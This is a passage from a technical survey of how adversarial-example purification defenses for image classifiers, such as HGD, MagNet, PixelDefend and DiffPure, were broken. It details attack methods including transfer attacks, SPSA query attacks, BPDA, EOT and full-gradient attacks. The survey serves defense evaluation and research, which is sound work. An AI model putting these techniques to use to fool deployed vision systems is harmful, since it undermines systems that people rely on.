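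More recent attacks are far stronger. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) compared over a hundred transfer attacks under common settings. The results below are for adversarial images computed on ResNet-50 with an L-infinity budget of ε = 16.

| Attack | Undefended Inception v3 | HGD | Adversarially trained classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
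| Iterated FGSM | 17.7% | 5.9% | 39.7% |
| Momentum | 37.4% | 17.9% | 40.6% |
| Random resizing | 57.1% | 42.0% | 41.4% |
| OPS | 98.7% | 98.1% | 60.9% |

OPS, the attack Guo and colleagues introduced in 2025, had the highest success rate against HGD in the benchmark's untargeted tests. OPS extends the idea behind random resizing. At each step, the attacker adds random noise to the image, applies randomly chosen chains of up to four transformations, and averages the resulting gradients.

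The adversarially trained classifier does worst against weak attacks, probably because it misclassifies many unattacked images. But its error rate rises by only about 21 percentage points between the weakest attack in the table and the strongest, compared with 92 for HGD. Against OPS, HGD does worse than adversarial training, though it did better in Liao and colleagues' tests.

In Guo and colleagues' tests, the denoiser did little against such attacks. They computed adversarial images on a ResNet-18 at ε = 16 and tried them on a ResNet-101 with and without HGD. HGD reduced the success rate of a 2021 attack that averages gradients from nearby points from 62.2% to 54.0%. The default version of OPS, which needs 260 gradient computations per image, succeeded 88.8% of the time without HGD and 90.6% with it. The version that uses the most computation, with 9,010 gradients per image, reached 97.1%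 without HGD and 97.8% with it.

Even targeted attacks now work against HGD, though contest entrants had found that they hardly transferred. Wang and colleagues report an 86.8% success rate for a targeted attack that runs for 300 steps on a single ResNet-50 and searches for the most useful image transformations as it goes.

These figures depend heavily on the set-up. An attack that shuffles and rotates blocks of the image fooled HGD on 84.7% of images in Wang and colleagues' benchmark, but on only 63.7% in *Perspective-Invariant Attack with Enhanced Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2026), which used the same type of source network and the same budget. That paper's own attack, which distorts the image as if the viewer had moved, fooled it on 76.4%.

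That paper also contains the best recent result for HGD. When the denoiser protected a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, it cut the success rate of the paper's strongest attack from 64.5% to 38.8%. The attack was built on a convolutional network, so it had to transfer to a very different architecture as well as get past the denoiser. HGD can evidently still help when an attack already transfers poorly. The paper includes no test of OPS on this combination.

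A still higher figure, 99.4%, comes from an attack with a looser limit, so its results do not belong in the same ranking as OPS. *Latent Transfer Attack* (Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues, 2026) alters an image through the compressed representation used by an image generator, which produces broad, smooth changes that are hard for a purifier to separate from the picture. The attack penalizes changes above ε = 16 but still allows them. The image quality reported for the ResNet-50 version, which fooled HGD on 91.3% of images, implies a root-mean-square change of about 20, so many pixels must exceed the nominal budget. In a study with eight participants, people took 19% of the altered images for originals, compared with 91.5% of the unaltered ones.

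### An attacker who sees only the outputs

An attacker with query access does not need a source model, because every answer from the defended system already includes the effect of the denoiser. Suppose the system returns probabilities. The attacker picks a direction v in which to change the image, takes a small step h each way, and compares the losses:

[L(f(D(x + hv)), y) − L(f(D(x − hv)), y)] / 2h ≈ v · ∇ₓL(f(D(x)), y)

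The right-hand side is the slope, along v, of the loss computed through the denoiser and classifier. By measuring this slope along enough directions, the attacker can estimate the gradient used to break HGD in the white-box tests, without knowing that the system contains a denoiser.

In the earlier two-input example, the clean point (0.5, −0.5) had a defended score of 1. An attacker who submits (0.6, −0.5) and then (0.5, −0.4) gets scores of 1.1 and 0.9. From these, the attacker can tell that the score rises with the first input and falls equally fast with the second. The attacker therefore lowers the first and raises the second, which is the attack that defeated the defended system.

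An attacker who tested each value separately would need about 536,000 queries to estimate a single gradient for a photograph with 268,000 values. Practical methods, such as SPSA, change all the values at once in random directions and accept a rougher estimate. HGD is easier to attack this way than some defenses because it adds no randomness to the outputs being compared. If the system returns only labels, an attacker can start from a heavily altered image that the system already misclassifies and move gradually toward the original, checking that the label stays wrong.

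The main obstacle for these attackers is the number of queries they need. *Improving Adversarial Transferability with Local Perturbation Augmentation* (2026) notes that extensive querying is often infeasible, which is why transfer attacks have received more attention. A company could also limit queries or watch for suspicious ones, but that protection would come from the service rather than the denoiser.

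The transfer results do not show how many queries HGD would withstand. Zhou and colleagues' white-box test on CIFAR-10 offers some indirect evidence, because AutoAttack includes one attack that uses only the model's outputs. But its other attacks use gradients, and the test measured accuracy against the whole set, so the result does not show what queries alone can do.

### How long the black-box claim held

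HGD resisted the transfer attacks that were common when Liao and colleagues introduced it. At ε = 16, that resistance lasted less than two years, until Dong and colleagues tested HGD in 2019, and OPS has since removed almost all of it for convolutional classifiers. Athalye and Carlini were right to expect HGD to do badly against black-box attackers.

There is much less evidence for small budgets. Dong, Guo, Wang and their colleagues all used ε = 16, the largest budget in the contest, and Xie and colleagues did not report results separately for their four budgets. At ε = 4, HGD may still stop many transferred perturbations, as it did in Liao and colleagues' tests.

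However, all of these attackers computed their images on models without a denoiser. An attacker who suspected that a system used HGD could train a similar denoiser with TSAIL's public code, put it in front of a source model and compute gradients through both. They would still have no access to the target, but would probably need a smaller perturbation to fool it.

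## Why did other purification defenses fail?

Carlini and Wagner (2017) had already shown, in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, that an attacker can defeat a purifier by training copies of it. They did this to MagNet, whose weights were kept secret. Other purifiers relied on operations that gave attackers no useful gradients, and attackers soon found ways around those too.

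### Secret weights: MagNet

*MagNet* (Meng, 2017) uses autoencoders trained only on clean images, which reconstruct ordinary images well and unusual ones badly. A detector rejects any image that differs too much from its reconstruction. A "reformer" then replaces each remaining image with a reconstruction before classification. In tests with ten attacks computed against the undefended classifier, MagNet rejected or correctly labeled at least 92% of the adversarial examples on MNIST and at least 76% on CIFAR-10.

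Meng reported that accuracy fell to zero when the attacker also had the reformer's weights, and did not expect anyone to solve that problem soon. Meng proposed training several autoencoders and picking one at random, so the attacker could not know which one to target. With eight autoencoders and the detectors switched off, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was about 81%.

This figure mostly reflects the attacker's chance of guessing the wrong autoencoder. An attack on one of the eight almost always worked when the defender picked the same one, but accuracy was about 92.5% when the defender picked any of the other seven. Averaged over a random pick, that gives 7/8 × 92.5% ≈ 81%. The test did not include an attacker who looked for a single perturbation that worked on all eight.

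Carlini and Wagner ran that kind of attack without access to the defender's autoencoders. They trained 32 of their own and searched for perturbations that got past all of them at once. These transferred to MagNet and produced the attacker's chosen label 99% of the time on MNIST and 100% on CIFAR-10. MagNet did make the attack slightly harder, since the average L2 distortion needed was 37% higher than for the bare classifier on MNIST and 50% higher on CIFAR-10, though Carlini and Wagner had not tuned their method to reduce it.

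### Gradient masking

MagNet's autoencoders were ordinary differentiable networks, so anyone with the weights could compute gradients through them. Some designers tried to prevent this. Prakash, Moran and colleagues (2018), in *Deflecting Adversarial Attacks with Pixel Deflection*, warned that attackers can easily get past differentiable defenses by "differentiating through them", and offered a non-differentiable one. Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017), in *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*, wrote that their defenses were strong because they were non-differentiable and random.

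This kind of gradient masking is easy to do and leaves a model's adversarial examples in place. Uesato and colleagues point out that a classifier becomes non-differentiable if it returns only its top label instead of probabilities, but the same images still fool it.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defenses from the 2018 machine-learning conference ICLR whose authors claimed white-box robustness. Seven of them relied on masked gradients, for one or more of these reasons:

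- The defense included an operation with no useful derivative, such as rounding.
- It made random choices, so a gradient computed for one choice was unreliable for the next.
- It ran such a long computation that gradients shrank toward zero or grew out of control on the way back to the pixels.

Athalye and colleagues defeated six of the seven defenses completely and the other partly. Uesato and colleagues reached similar conclusions in the same month with different methods.

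### Operations without a useful derivative: JPEG and Pixel Deflection

JPEG compression converts small blocks of an image into frequencies and rounds their strengths to a limited set of values. The rounding discards fine detail, which may include some of an attacker's perturbation. It also makes the output constant except at sudden jumps, so the derivative is zero almost everywhere.

Guo and colleagues tested JPEG compression, cropping, reduced color depth and two more elaborate transformations. Total variance minimization keeps a random selection of pixel values and finds a smooth image that fits them. Image quilting rebuilds the picture from a database of one million patches of clean photographs, so none of the attacker's own pixels remain. Guo and colleagues assumed that the attacker had the classifier's weights but did not know about the transformation. Against this attacker, the classifier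 correctly labeled 30% to 40% of ImageNet photographs with either total variance minimization or quilting. The best defenses, which also retrained the classifier on transformed images, exceeded 60%.

JPEG compression was one of the weaker defenses. Uesato and colleagues measured 15% accuracy at ε = 2 when they computed the attack on the classifier alone. Accuracy fell to 0% when they attacked JPEG and the classifier together, using a method that needs no derivatives.

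Athalye and colleagues instead found a way to keep using gradients. In backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), the attacker runs the real purifier forward but replaces it with a smooth stand-in when computing the gradient. A purifier D is supposed to return an image close to its input, so the simplest stand-in is the identity function, which returns its input unchanged and has a derivative of 1. This gives

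∇ₓL(f(D(x)), y) ≈ ∇_z L(f(z), y), evaluated at z = D(x)

In BPDA, the attacker purifies the current image, computes the classifier's gradient at the purified version, and uses that gradient to change the unpurified image. BPDA uses the same chain rule as the attack on HGD but replaces the purifier's Jacobian with the identity matrix.

For example, suppose a purifier rounds every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 32, and a higher value at one pixel would increase the classifier's loss. If that pixel is at 110, the purifier turns it into 96. Raising it to 111 doesn't change the output, so the true gradient is zero and ordinary PGD has no direction to follow. With BPDA, the attacker keeps raising the pixel, and at 113 the output jumps to 128. A change of 3, which is within a budget of ε = 4, has changed the classifier's input by 32.

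The attacker has to use the real purifier on the forward pass, because replacing it with the identity on both passes would give the oblivious attack on f. Athalye and colleagues found that using a stand-in on both passes was completely ineffective against the purifier PixelDefend. BPDA gradients are approximate, so the attack often needs more steps than usual, but the errors tend to average out over many steps.

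BPDA defeated both JPEG compression and reduced color depth by treating each as the identity function when computing gradients. Total variance minimization and quilting involve random choices, so Athalye and colleagues also averaged gradients over those choices. Accuracy under the strongest defense fell from more than 60% to 0% at the smallest perturbation budget Guo and colleagues had considered, and every targeted attack succeeded. Athalye and colleagues noted that the defense might do better if the details of quilting were secret.

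Pixel Deflection picks 100 pixels at random, mostly outside the main object in the picture, and replaces each with another pixel from a small window around it. It then smooths the image with a wavelet filter, which shrinks weak detail at several scales. Prakash and colleagues reasoned that the natural-looking noise from the replaced pixels would disrupt adversarial perturbations more than it would disrupt classification.

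They tested six attacks on photographs that a ResNet-50 had originally labeled correctly. Accuracy under these attacks was between 4.8% and 26.3% without the defense, and between 81.5% and 98.0% with it, using a majority vote over ten random runs. They described the attacks as white-box, but the attacker had only the classifier's weights and did not account for the defense. They left out PGD because, they said, it did not scale well to large images.

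Athalye and Carlini attacked the defense with PGD, using BPDA for the pixel replacement, and cut accuracy to 0% at ε = 4. Their targeted attack succeeded 97% of the time, even though they counted a success only if the defense returned the chosen label in nine out of ten runs. BPDA probably worked so well because replacing 100 pixels changes only about 0.1% of a 299 by 299 image, so the output stays close to the input.

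### Random choices: resizing and padding

The iyswim team described its NIPS competition defense in a paper by Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2017), *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization*. In the version they tested there, a 299 by 299 image gets a random size of up to 330 pixels and a random position in a 331 by 331 frame. An image of size r can go in (331 − r + 1)² positions, so the number of possible patterns is

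Σ (331 − r + 1)² = 12,528, for r from 299 to 330

Xie and colleagues considered attackers who did not know about the defense, attackers who targeted one fixed pattern, and attackers who targeted 21 fixed patterns at once. These are the accuracies for Inception v3 on photographs it had originally labeled correctly:

| Attack | Unaware of the defense | One pattern | 21 patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, ε = 10 | 52.4% | 51.8% | 32.8% |
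| DeepFool | 98.3% | 98.2% | 81.3% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 96.9% | 97.4% | 62.9% |

DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack search for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, so the altered image lands just across the classifier's decision boundary, and a slight change can move it back. In another of the team's experiments, resizing the image by a single pixel restored accuracy to 97.8% under the Carlini–Wagner attack. The high scores were therefore due in large part to the choice of attacks.

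Accuracy also fell sharply when the attacker accounted for more patterns, which was a reason to try still more. The team wrote that an attack on all 12,528 patterns was "computationally impossible" and might not converge.

But an attacker does not need to try every pattern. Athalye and other researchers had already developed a method called expectation over transformation (EOT), in which the attacker aims for a perturbation that works on average across the random choices. If t is a randomly chosen pattern, the gradient of the average loss equals the average of the gradients:

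∇ₓ E[L(f(t(x)), y)] = E[∇ₓL(f(t(x)), y)] ≈ (1/k) · Σᵢ ∇ₓL(f(tᵢ(x)), y)

At each step, the attacker draws k new patterns, computes the gradient for each and averages the gradients. The number of draws needed depends on how much the gradients vary between patterns, not on how many patterns exist. The 21-pattern attack used the same patterns at every step, so its perturbations fitted those patterns closely and often failed on others. The Carlini–Wagner version left accuracy at 0.6% on those 21 patterns and 62.9% on randomly drawn ones.

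Athalye and colleagues used new patterns at every step and cut accuracy from 32.8% to 0.0% at ε = 8, counting an attack as successful only if it fooled the classifier in ten runs out of ten. Uesato and colleagues used a smaller budget of ε = 2 and measured 36% accuracy under the 21-pattern attack and about 1% when they optimized over random patterns. Both groups attacked random resizing in front of an ordinary classifier, while the competition entry had used an adversarially trained one.

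### A long computation: PixelDefend

*PixelDefend* (Song et al., 2017) is based on the idea that adversarial examples are improbable images. It uses PixelCNN, a generative model that estimates how likely each value in an image is, given the values before it. PixelCNN typically assigned adversarial images a much lower probability than ordinary ones. To make an image more probable, PixelDefend goes through it row by row and replaces each value with the most likely one within 16 of the original. A CIFAR-10 image requires 3,072 of these choices, each dependent on the ones before it.

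In the original tests at ε = 8, the strongest attacks reduced an undefended ResNet to 0% accuracy on CIFAR-10. PixelDefend raised accuracy to 46%, or to 70% with a classifier also trained on FGSM examples. The attacker computed the adversarial test examples on the classifier alone.

Song and colleagues tried to attack the whole system by treating the purification process as one very deep network and running an iterated attack through it. The gradients vanished, and the attack returned the original images unchanged. Processing 100 images took about ten hours. The researchers saw these results as evidence that adversarial examples for the combined system were hard to find, but they invited others to try.

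The result was suspicious because an attacker with access to the whole system did worse than one who knew only the classifier. Athalye and colleagues list this kind of reversal as a sign of gradient masking.

Uesato and colleagues avoided backpropagation altogether with SPSA, short for simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation. It makes the same paired comparisons as the query attack described earlier, but averages the results over many random directions. Writing F(x) for the loss L(f(D(x)), y), the attacker draws n random vectors v₁, …, vₙ, with every entry either +1 or −1, and estimates the gradient as

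ĝ = (1/n) · Σᵢ [(F(x + hvᵢ) − F(x − hvᵢ)) / 2h] · vᵢ

The bracket is the slope along vᵢ, and multiplying it by vᵢ turns it into a rough estimate for every pixel value at once.

Suppose an image has only two pixels and the true gradient is (3, 1). Probing along (1, 1) gives a slope of 3 + 1 = 4 and the estimate (4, 4). Probing along (1, −1) gives a slope of 3 − 1 = 2 and the estimate (2, −2). Both estimates are wrong because each pixel's entry includes the other pixel's effect, but their average is (3, 1). With thousands of pixels, these unwanted effects cancel only approximately, so the attacker averages many probes. Each probe takes two runs of the system, however many pixels there are.

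SPSA is also useful against rounding, because a step of size h can cross a jump between rounded values that the exact derivative misses. Uesato and colleagues used SPSA this way to reduce the accuracy of the JPEG defense to 0%.

A modified version of PixelDefend that adjusts all the pixels together instead of one at a time kept 75% accuracy at ε = 8 against FGSM examples computed on the classifier without the purifier, but less than 10% against SPSA. Even the SPSA result may overestimate the system's robustness, because SPSA must run the slow purifier many times and a longer attack could find more adversarial examples.

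Athalye and colleagues attacked the original pixel-by-pixel version of PixelDefend using BPDA and got a similar result, 9% accuracy at the same budget. They treated PixelDefend as the identity on the backward pass, so they didn't have to compute gradients through its thousands of steps. They also put it in front of a classifier adversarially trained with Mądry and colleagues' method, and found that it added no robustness.

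The defense assumed that adversarial examples are improbable under PixelCNN, and this assumption failed too. Uesato and colleagues used PixelCNN as a detector, with a threshold that flagged 1% of natural images. It caught 99.7% of adversarial examples from an attacker unaware of it. When the attacker also adjusted each image to make it more probable under PixelCNN, the detector caught none, and the adversarial images were more probable than the natural ones they came from.

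Defense-GAN, the defense that Athalye and colleagues only partly broke, works in a similar way. It replaces a handwritten digit with the closest match that an image generator can produce. BPDA succeeded on 45% of digits, but the attackers also found adversarial digits among the generator's own outputs, which a perfect purifier would return unchanged. They concluded that the defense's remaining accuracy came from imperfections in its search for a match.

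### After the methods were known: ME-Net

By 2019, defenders could test their own work with the same tools. The ME-Net paper did so and still overestimated its defense's robustness. ME-Net deletes a large share of an image's pixels at random and fills the gaps with a technique for reconstructing incomplete tables of numbers. The classifier trains on images processed this way.

ME-Net's original evaluation included black-box, white-box and adaptive attacks. The most effective was PGD with BPDA, which replaced the purification step with the identity when computing gradients. When Tramèr and colleagues repeated this attack on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8, they also found 35% accuracy for a standard ME-Net and 50% for one with adversarial training.

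"On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses" examined ME-Net because it resembled Pixel Deflection and the defenses from Guo and colleagues, to find out why similar attacks had seemed to fail this time. The main reason was that ME-Net's original evaluation dealt with the missing derivative but not properly with the randomness. It restarted the attack several times, but each step within a run still followed a gradient from a single random choice of pixels. The evaluation also included two gradient-free attacks, but these do poorly when the defense's output keeps changing.

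Tramèr and colleagues combined BPDA with EOT, averaging the gradient over 40 random choices at each step:

| Version of ME-Net | BPDA only | BPDA and EOT |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 35% | 15% |
| Adversarial training | 50% | 32% |

Adversarial training alone gives the same type of classifier more than 40% accuracy, so adding ME-Net made it less robust. This is probably because the designers generated the training examples with the weaker attack, so the classifier never learned to handle the worst ones.

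The standard version's remaining 15% accuracy appears to come from the classifier rather than the purifier. When Tramèr and colleagues removed the purification step and attacked the classifier directly, they could not get its accuracy below 10%. This was surprising for a network without adversarial training, and it suggests that training on damaged and repaired images helps a little.

### How HGD was different

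HGD did not mask gradients, so attackers could break it without BPDA, EOT or SPSA. It had looked strong only because its designers never attacked the denoiser and classifier together.

APE-GAN, a purifier from 2017, had the same weakness. It was a network trained to turn FGSM examples back into normal-looking images, using a second network to evaluate the results. Carlini and Wagner ran an existing attack through the purifier and classifier together and succeeded on every image. The attacked images were an average distance of 4.3 from the originals before purification and 5.8 afterwards, so the purifier increased the distortion. Zhou and colleagues later saw the same effect with HGD.

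PixelDefend and ME-Net tested attacks on their complete systems, but masked gradients made those attacks less effective than they should have been. An attack on the complete HGD system would have shown clearly whether that defense worked.

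## Do diffusion-based purifiers survive adaptive attack?

Diffusion-based purifiers partly survive adaptive attack. Against the strongest attacks at ε = 8, the best-studied one, DiffPure, still classifies roughly 40% to 45% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, whereas HGD failed on every ImageNet photograph at ε = 2. But the DiffPure paper had reported 70.64%, and other researchers needed several attempts to find out how much that figure overstated its robustness.

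A diffusion model generates images using a network trained to predict the random noise added, at many different strengths, to ordinary pictures. It starts from pure noise and runs the network many times, removing a little noise each time. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) introduced DiffPure, which uses such a model as a purifier. DiffPure adds a moderate amount of noise to the input, uses the model to remove the noise step by step, and passes the resulting clean image to an ordinary classifier.

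HGD was trained to correct perturbations from seven attacks on particular classifiers. DiffPure's diffusion model is trained without adversarial examples or the classifier it protects, so it can't overfit to one set of attacks.

### Adding noise and removing it

Time t runs from 0, the original input, to 1, almost pure noise. The noisy image at time t is

xₜ = √α(t) · x′ + √(1 − α(t)) · z

where x′ is the input, which may be adversarial, and z is Gaussian noise with a variance of 1. The function α(t) falls from 1 at the start to nearly 0 at the end.

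Nie and colleagues used t = 0.1 for CIFAR-10. With a standard noise schedule, α is then about 0.90, which gives xₜ ≈ 0.95x′ + 0.32z. Diffusion models usually scale pixel values to between −1 and 1, so noise of 0.32 corresponds to about 41 on the 0 to 255 scale. An attacker with a budget of ε = 8 can contribute at most 7.6 to a pixel of the noisy image, less than a fifth of the typical noise. The perturbation can still survive, because an attacker's changes can add up across pixels while random noise mostly cancels out.

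The model then takes the image from t back to 0 in about 100 small steps. At each step, the network estimates the noise in the image, and the program removes some of it and adds a smaller amount of fresh noise.

A larger t adds more noise, which hides more of the perturbation but also more of the picture, and the model may fill the gaps with details from a different kind of object. Nie and colleagues found that as t increased, accuracy on unaltered images fell steadily, while accuracy under attack rose and then fell. The system labeled 91.0% of unaltered images correctly at t = 0.075 and 89.0% at t = 0.1.

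They also offered two theoretical arguments. First, they proved that noisy clean images and noisy adversarial images become more alike, as distributions, when t increases. This concerns images in bulk, however, and an attacker only needs one bad image near each original. Second, they proved that, with high probability, the purified image x̂ satisfies

‖x̂ − x‖ ≤ ‖δ‖ + (terms that grow with t)

where δ is the attacker's perturbation. This bound is lowest at t = 0, when the purifier does nothing, so it never guarantees that the purified image is closer to the original than the attacked one was.

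In practice, DiffPure's output is further from the original image than the attacked image was. In *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, Liu and Wei (2025) attacked CIFAR-10 images with PGD and then purified them. Purification increased the average L2 distance from the originals from 1.08 to 3.64 and the largest change to any pixel value from 8 to about 81. It also lowered a standard measure of visual similarity. HGD had also moved images away from the originals, but in directions that suited one classifier, whereas DiffPure replaces much of the fine detail with new detail.

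### Why a fair attack is expensive

An attacker needs the gradient of the loss through every denoising step. *DiffAttack* (2023) lists three obstacles: the gradients can vanish or explode over so many steps, backpropagation takes too much memory, and the purifier is random. DiffPure therefore combines the difficulties of attacking PixelDefend and random resizing.

Memory was the most immediate problem, because backpropagation normally stores the internal values of every network evaluation, so 100 denoising steps need about 100 times as much memory as one. Many earlier evaluations therefore used BPDA, which skips the purifier when computing gradients. For a stronger test, Nie and colleagues used the adjoint method, which reconstructs the gradient by solving a second equation instead of storing intermediate results. This gives the full gradient in theory, but its accuracy depends on the numerical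 solver.

Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, used a simpler approximation to compute gradients. A diffusion model can remove the same total amount of noise in fewer, larger steps, so they used ordinary backpropagation through a shortened version of the purifier. They then tested the resulting images on the full purifier.

Gradient checkpointing avoids the approximation. Let Dₜ be one denoising step, which turns xₜ and a noise sample zₜ into xₜ₋₁. On the forward run, the attacker saves each intermediate image and noise sample but discards the network's internal values. On the way back, the attacker reloads xₜ, repeats that single step with the same noise, and computes

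gₜ = Jₜ(xₜ)ᵀ · gₜ₋₁

where gₜ is the gradient of the loss with respect to xₜ and Jₜ is the Jacobian of the step. The attacker then discards the internal values again and moves to the next step. This is the chain rule that broke HGD, applied about 100 times.

Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, measured memory use with and without checkpointing on another iterative purifier. Ordinary backpropagation used more memory with every step and no longer fit on their GPU after 150 steps. Checkpointing kept memory use constant but made the attack take about twice as long.

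Randomness adds to the cost. Attackers deal with it by averaging gradients over several noise draws at each attack step, as they had for random resizing. An attack with 200 PGD steps, 20 draws per step and 100 denoising steps needs

200 × 20 × 100 = 400,000

network evaluations for one image, not counting the backward passes or the repeated steps. This is why researchers test diffusion purifiers on a few hundred images instead of the full CIFAR-10 test set of 10,000. With 512 images, an accuracy of 45% has a standard error of about two percentage points.

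Checkpointing is also easy to get wrong. In *DiffBreak*, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) found faults in several earlier implementations. In one case, rounding in a software library could make the backward pass evaluate the network at slightly different diffusion times from the forward pass. In others, the code ignored some of the paths through which the input affects the output. Each fault weakens the attack and so makes the purifier look better.

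### From 70.64% to about 45%

The table shows results for DiffPure on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8, with each attacked image purified once at test time. The classifiers are WideResNets trained without adversarial training. APGD is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size and is one of the attacks in AutoAttack.

| Test | Classifier | Attack | Gradient method | Noise draws per step | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
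| Nie and colleagues, 2022 | WRN-28-10 | AutoAttack | Adjoint | 20 | 70.64% |
| Lee and Kim, 2023 | WRN-28-10 | PGD | Adjoint | 20 | 74.38% |
| Lee and Kim, 2023 | WRN-28-10 | PGD | Shortened purifier | 20 | 46.84% |
| Du and colleagues, 2026 | WRN-28-10 | APGD | Exact, checkpointing | 20 | 45.69% |
| Du and colleagues, 2026 | WRN-28-10 | PGD | Exact, checkpointing | 20 | 43.53% |
| Li and colleagues, 2024 | WRN-70-16 | PGD | Exact, checkpointing | 20 | 45.83% |

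Lee and Kim changed only how they computed the gradient between their two results, and accuracy fell by 27.5 percentage points. Most of the fall since 2022 therefore came from replacing the adjoint method. Moving from the shortened purifier to exact gradients made little further difference.

The choice of attack also mattered. With gradients from the shortened purifier, AutoAttack left DiffPure with 63.6% accuracy, 17 points more than PGD did. AutoAttack is less suited to randomized defenses like DiffPure than to adversarially trained classifiers, which always give the same output for the same input. BPDA was the weakest of the three attacks, leaving 81.5% accuracy.

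The last row comes from the paper that introduced ADBM, whose co-authors include Xiaolin Hu of the HGD team. The classifier appears to be the larger WRN-70-16, because the paper compares its result with the 71.29% that Nie and colleagues reported for that network. Li and colleagues tried to lower accuracy further by doubling the number of noise draws, which gave 45.64%, and by doubling the attack steps, which gave 46.16%. These differences could easily be due to chance. The attack had apparently reached its limit, though a different kind might do better.

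Li and colleagues then tried to improve the purifier with ADBM. DiffPure's backward process is trained on noisy versions of clean images, but in an attack it starts from a noisy version of an adversarial one. ADBM trains the process to start from the noisy adversarial image and end at the clean one. Training removes a share kₜ of the adversarial perturbation from the image at time t, and kₜ grows from 0 at the noisiest point to 1 at the end. On CIFAR-10, ADBM was 4.4 points more accurate than DiffPure on average under the stronger attacks, with similar accuracy on unaltered images.

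Other purifiers lost more accuracy than DiffPure did. GDMP, which steers the backward process toward the input image, had 75.6% accuracy under BPDA and 24.1% under Lee and Kim's attack. DISCO, which had done well against attackers unaware of it, fell from 47.2% to 0%. Du and colleagues examined a purifier that makes 1,500 small random moves toward more probable images, for which its designers had reported 54.9% under BPDA. A version with smoother activation functions, which suit gradient attacks better, had 49.8% accuracy under BPDA but 6.1% with exact gradients.

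### One purification or many

DiffPure may give different labels for the same image on different runs, so its accuracy also depends on how testers count a success. Suppose it labels an attacked image correctly 90% of the time. If testers purify the image once, the chance that it counts as a success is 90%. If they purify it ten times and require every label to be correct, the chance is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. If they use the majority label from the ten runs, the chance is more than 99%.

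Kassis and colleagues tested DiffPure with WRN-70-16 under two scoring rules, using AutoAttack with exact gradients on 256 images. Accuracy was 17.2% when any mistake in ten purifications counted as a failure, and 39.5% with a majority vote. The strict rule suits a service where an attacker can submit the same image repeatedly and needs only one success, a risk that Wang, Fu and colleagues had also raised in *DiffHammer* (2024). But any randomized defense eventually fails under that rule given enough tries, so Kassis and colleagues recommend that defenders use a majority vote.

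Du and colleagues argue that testing can also understate a purifier's robustness, because an attack that stops at the first wrong answer may count as a success on an image the purifier would nearly always label correctly. They therefore saved the final adversarial images and purified each one 50 more times. Combining the 50 results lowered DiffPure's accuracy slightly, from 45.7% to 42.8% under APGD and from 43.5% to 41.8% under PGD, but raised its accuracy on unaltered images from about 89% to 93%. Combining results makes the system more likely to settle on its most frequent answer, which helps on images it usually gets right and hurts on those it usually gets wrong.

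A single run can also give a misleading result by chance. In a test on 60 images, three rounds with one purification per image gave accuracies of 48.3%, 56.7% and 58.3%. With 50 purifications per image, the results ranged only from 55.0% to 58.3%.

Two groups with separate code found that DiffPure keeps about 40% accuracy at ε = 8 when it combines many purifications, but this figure applies only to attacks that stay within the pixel budget. Kassis and colleagues also designed an attack that makes smooth changes over wide areas, limited by a measure of visual similarity instead of ε. DiffPure's noise covers fine detail much better than broad patterns, and its accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to about 3% even with a majority vote. An adversarially trained classifier behind the purifier did not help, and accuracy was 0.8%.

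### How much of the protection is randomness?

Liu and Wei estimate that DiffPure's random draws account for about 170 times as much variation in its output images as changes to the input within the attack budget do. The attacker computes a perturbation for one set of draws, and the purifier then uses another. Averaging over draws helps, but the resulting perturbation targets the purifier's typical behavior rather than the run that will decide the label. Liu and Wei compare this to a transfer attack.

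To separate the effect of randomness from that of purification, they gave the attacker the random draws the purifier would use. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8, DiffPure's accuracy under PGD was 71.9% without averaging, 59.3% with averaging and 23.7% with known draws. They conclude that randomness accounts for most of the reported gains and that 23.7% is the purifier's actual robustness.

The true gap is probably smaller than the measured one. Their averaged attack left 59.3% robust accuracy, while Lee and Kim, Li and colleagues, and Du and colleagues all got below 47%, so a stronger averaged attack would have narrowed the gap. Researchers also don't usually assume that a white-box attacker knows the random draws, and an image that fools DiffPure with one set of draws may fail with the next.

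Nie and colleagues tried a backward process that adds no fresh noise, so that only the initial noise is random. Accuracy fell from 70.6% to 39.9%, which they took as evidence that randomness strengthens the defense. When Li and colleagues made a similar change and attacked with exact gradients, accuracy fell only from 45.8% to 41.2%. Most of the benefit that Nie and colleagues had attributed to the random backward process therefore came from weaknesses in their attack.

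The protection that remains when the attacker knows the draws comes from what Liu and Wei call compression. They took many slightly different versions of an image and purified them all with the same draws, which reduced their average distance from their center from 1.00 to 0.24. The purifier moved the whole group away from the original image but also drew it together, so the attacker's changes had less effect on the output. More noise increased the compression. With 10 noise steps, distances shrank to 55% of their original size and accuracy was 0.1%. With 50 steps, distances shrank to 30% and accuracy was 8.6%.

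Some researchers have responded by removing the randomness. *PurSAMERE* (Hoang, Krumscheid and colleagues, 2026) searches near the input for an image that a diffusion-type model can reconstruct well from noisy copies. It also checks slightly altered versions of each candidate, to avoid isolated images that the model happens to reconstruct well. The noise samples are fixed, and the attacker in the paper's tests knows them. The researchers accept that such an attacker is less realistic, but the test needs no averaging and its result does not depend on random draws.

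### Purifiers that contain an optimization loop

PurSAMERE belongs to a group of purifiers that solve an optimization problem for every image. TARO is another, which Wesego and Rooshenas (2026), in *TARO*, introduced in May 2026. In its simplest version, each round adds a little noise to one copy of the current image and more noise to another, and a diffusion model denoises both. The first result, u_f, keeps fine detail but may keep some of the attack too. The second, u_c, is smoother and safer but less accurate. TARO moves the image toward

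u_c + γ · (u_f − u_c)

where γ controls how much fine detail to restore. With γ = 1, the target is u_f. The best value against L-infinity attacks was about 1.5, which exaggerates the difference between the two results. TARO repeats this many times with new noise.

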